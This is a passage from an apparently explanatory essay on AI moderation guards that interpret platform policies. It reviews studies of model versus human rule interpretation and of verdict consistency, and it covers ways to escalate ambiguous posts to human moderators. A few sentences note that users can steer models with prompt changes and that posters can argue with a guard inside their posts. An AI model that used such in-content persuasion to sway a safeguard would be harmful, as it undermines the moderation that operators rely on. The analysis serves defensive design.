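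Posner later described a second experiment, in which human judges and models decided which state's or country's law governed a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

These results partly support the interpreter view, since the models put legal authority ahead of sympathy for one side. But sympathy for a defendant differs from a safety prior, because developers train models to treat threats and self-harm as dangerous and don't train them to favour sympathetic defendants. The models' formalism may also be hard to adjust. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to act more like the human judges, and none worked. An operator who adds "apply these rules in the light of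 their purpose" to a policy therefore can't assume that the guard will do so.

The study by He and colleagues is closer to moderation. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity among five models is a strict test, since all five would agree in only 0.87⁵ ≈ 50% of conversations if each independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time. But for two principles the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations, which small individual error rates can't explain.

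One of these two principles requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". An answer about a spreadsheet formula indicates no such desire, so a literal reader would fail it, while a reader who considers the principle's purpose would pass it. Anthropic wrote the principles for choosing the better of two responses. He and colleagues turned them into requirements for every response, which probably created much of the disagreement. Platform policies consist mostly of prohibitions, so guards should produce conflicting verdicts less often when they apply them.

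The same study tested whether instructions on how to read a rule help, using 12 strategies adapted from legal practice, including a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that looks to the purpose. For the five most disputed principles, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they received no strategy. Without one, they leaned towards broad readings, though not for every principle. In the forum's policy, a broad reading of Rule 1 would catch more posts and a broad reading of Rule 3 would excuse more. An operator who doesn't specify a reading leaves both choices to the model.

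He and colleagues also had software rewrite five principles until one model gave the same verdict under all 12 strategies as often as possible. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. One dissent among the 12 gives

−(1/12) log₂(1/12) − (11/12) log₂(11/12) ≈ 0.41.

Rewriting one principle lowered its average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. The original required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version required it not to "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the two saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a response that never mentions torture arguably fails the original and clearly satisfies the new version. The new wording removed the doubt about such responses by allowing them. As He and colleagues acknowledge, more consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's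 author intended.

Other legal scholars doubt that models are reliable enough for this work. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, warn lawyers against relying on chatbots to resolve disputed meanings. They found that models' judgements about language were highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and that a user could steer the models towards a preferred answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, found that slight changes to a question's format could reverse a model's conclusion, and that models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's. Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

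Part of this problem is smaller for guards. A lawyer can try many prompts and show the court the best result, but a forum's operator sets the prompt and players control only their posts. Players can still argue their case in those posts, and Coan and Surden (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models' legal answers shift in response to counterarguments. A player who knows Rule 3 can add a line asking for a fix, and the guard then has to decide whether the request is sincere.

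*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from contract law. It tests interpretation with questions about which term the parties would have written, using their actual term as the right answer. It finds that different legal actors and methods can recover the parties' intent from the surrounding text. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on guards, but it would be easy to try. A tester could remove an exception from a real policy, give the guard posts that the exception used to cover, and ask how the policy's author would probably have wanted to treat them. That would measure the purposive reading that CoPE's training leaves out.

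### When the policy gives no answer

If a policy doesn't settle a case, a guard can choose a reading, report doubt or send the case to a person. Its form of output limits which of these it can do:

| Output | Choose a reading | Report doubt | Send to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single 0 or 1 (CoPE) | Yes | No | No |
| A score (Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Shieldstral) | Yes | Partly, through a middling score | Yes, if the operator sets a range for review |
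| A list of broken rules (AdaGuard, LPG) | Yes | No | Only for whole rules, such as every Rule 1 flag |
| Reasoning and a label (gpt-oss-safeguard) | Yes | Yes, in the reasoning | Yes, if the policy offers "escalate" as a label |

Choosing a reading is the fastest option and often good enough. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model what a disputed word means assumes there is one correct answer, and that most critics question only whether the model can find it. There may be no correct answer to whether a park's ban on vehicles covers an ambulance. A guard that always returns a verdict hides such cases from the operator, who sees the same "violates" for an obvious exploit guide and for the tower post.

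Comparing several models may not reveal the doubt either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading regulation didn't address a point, two examiners read it one way and the third read it another, both coherently. But 22 of the 26 models gave grades in or near the range of the two who agreed. An operator who polled those models would have seen a near consensus on a question that divided the experts. The human majority was only two people, so the models' agreement doesn't show that their reading was the better one. According to the study, anyone who picks a model for its agreement with a human panel will also adopt the majority's reading.

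A guard's score is a useful measure of doubt only if it reflects the guard's chance of error. If it does, the operator can use it to decide which posts a moderator should review. For example, if a review costs 50 cents and a wrong verdict costs the forum $5, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, so the operator could send every post with a score between 0.1 and 0.9 to a moderator. But Casanova and colleagues found that models were about equally confident whether they had the right definition for the task, the wrong one or none. This makes a score a poor guide to whether the policy covers a post, though it may show that the post is unusual.

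A more direct method is to run the guard twice, telling it to read the rules narrowly the first time and broadly the second. On a narrow reading of Rule 3, the tower post is not a report because it addresses other players, but on a broad reading it is. If the two verdicts differ, the software sends the post to a moderator. This method requires a second call but works with any output, even CoPE's single token. It depends on the guard following the instruction, so the operator should first test it on posts that moderators have already found doubtful.

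Posner gives a reason to involve a person even if nobody can show that the person decides better. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said of a close call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Hart similarly writes that someone must take responsibility for deciding whether the words cover the case. On a forum, moderators can also write their decision into the policy. If they decide that public posts with working steps are not reports, they can add this to Rule 3, and the next post like the one about the tower becomes a clear case that a guard can handle.
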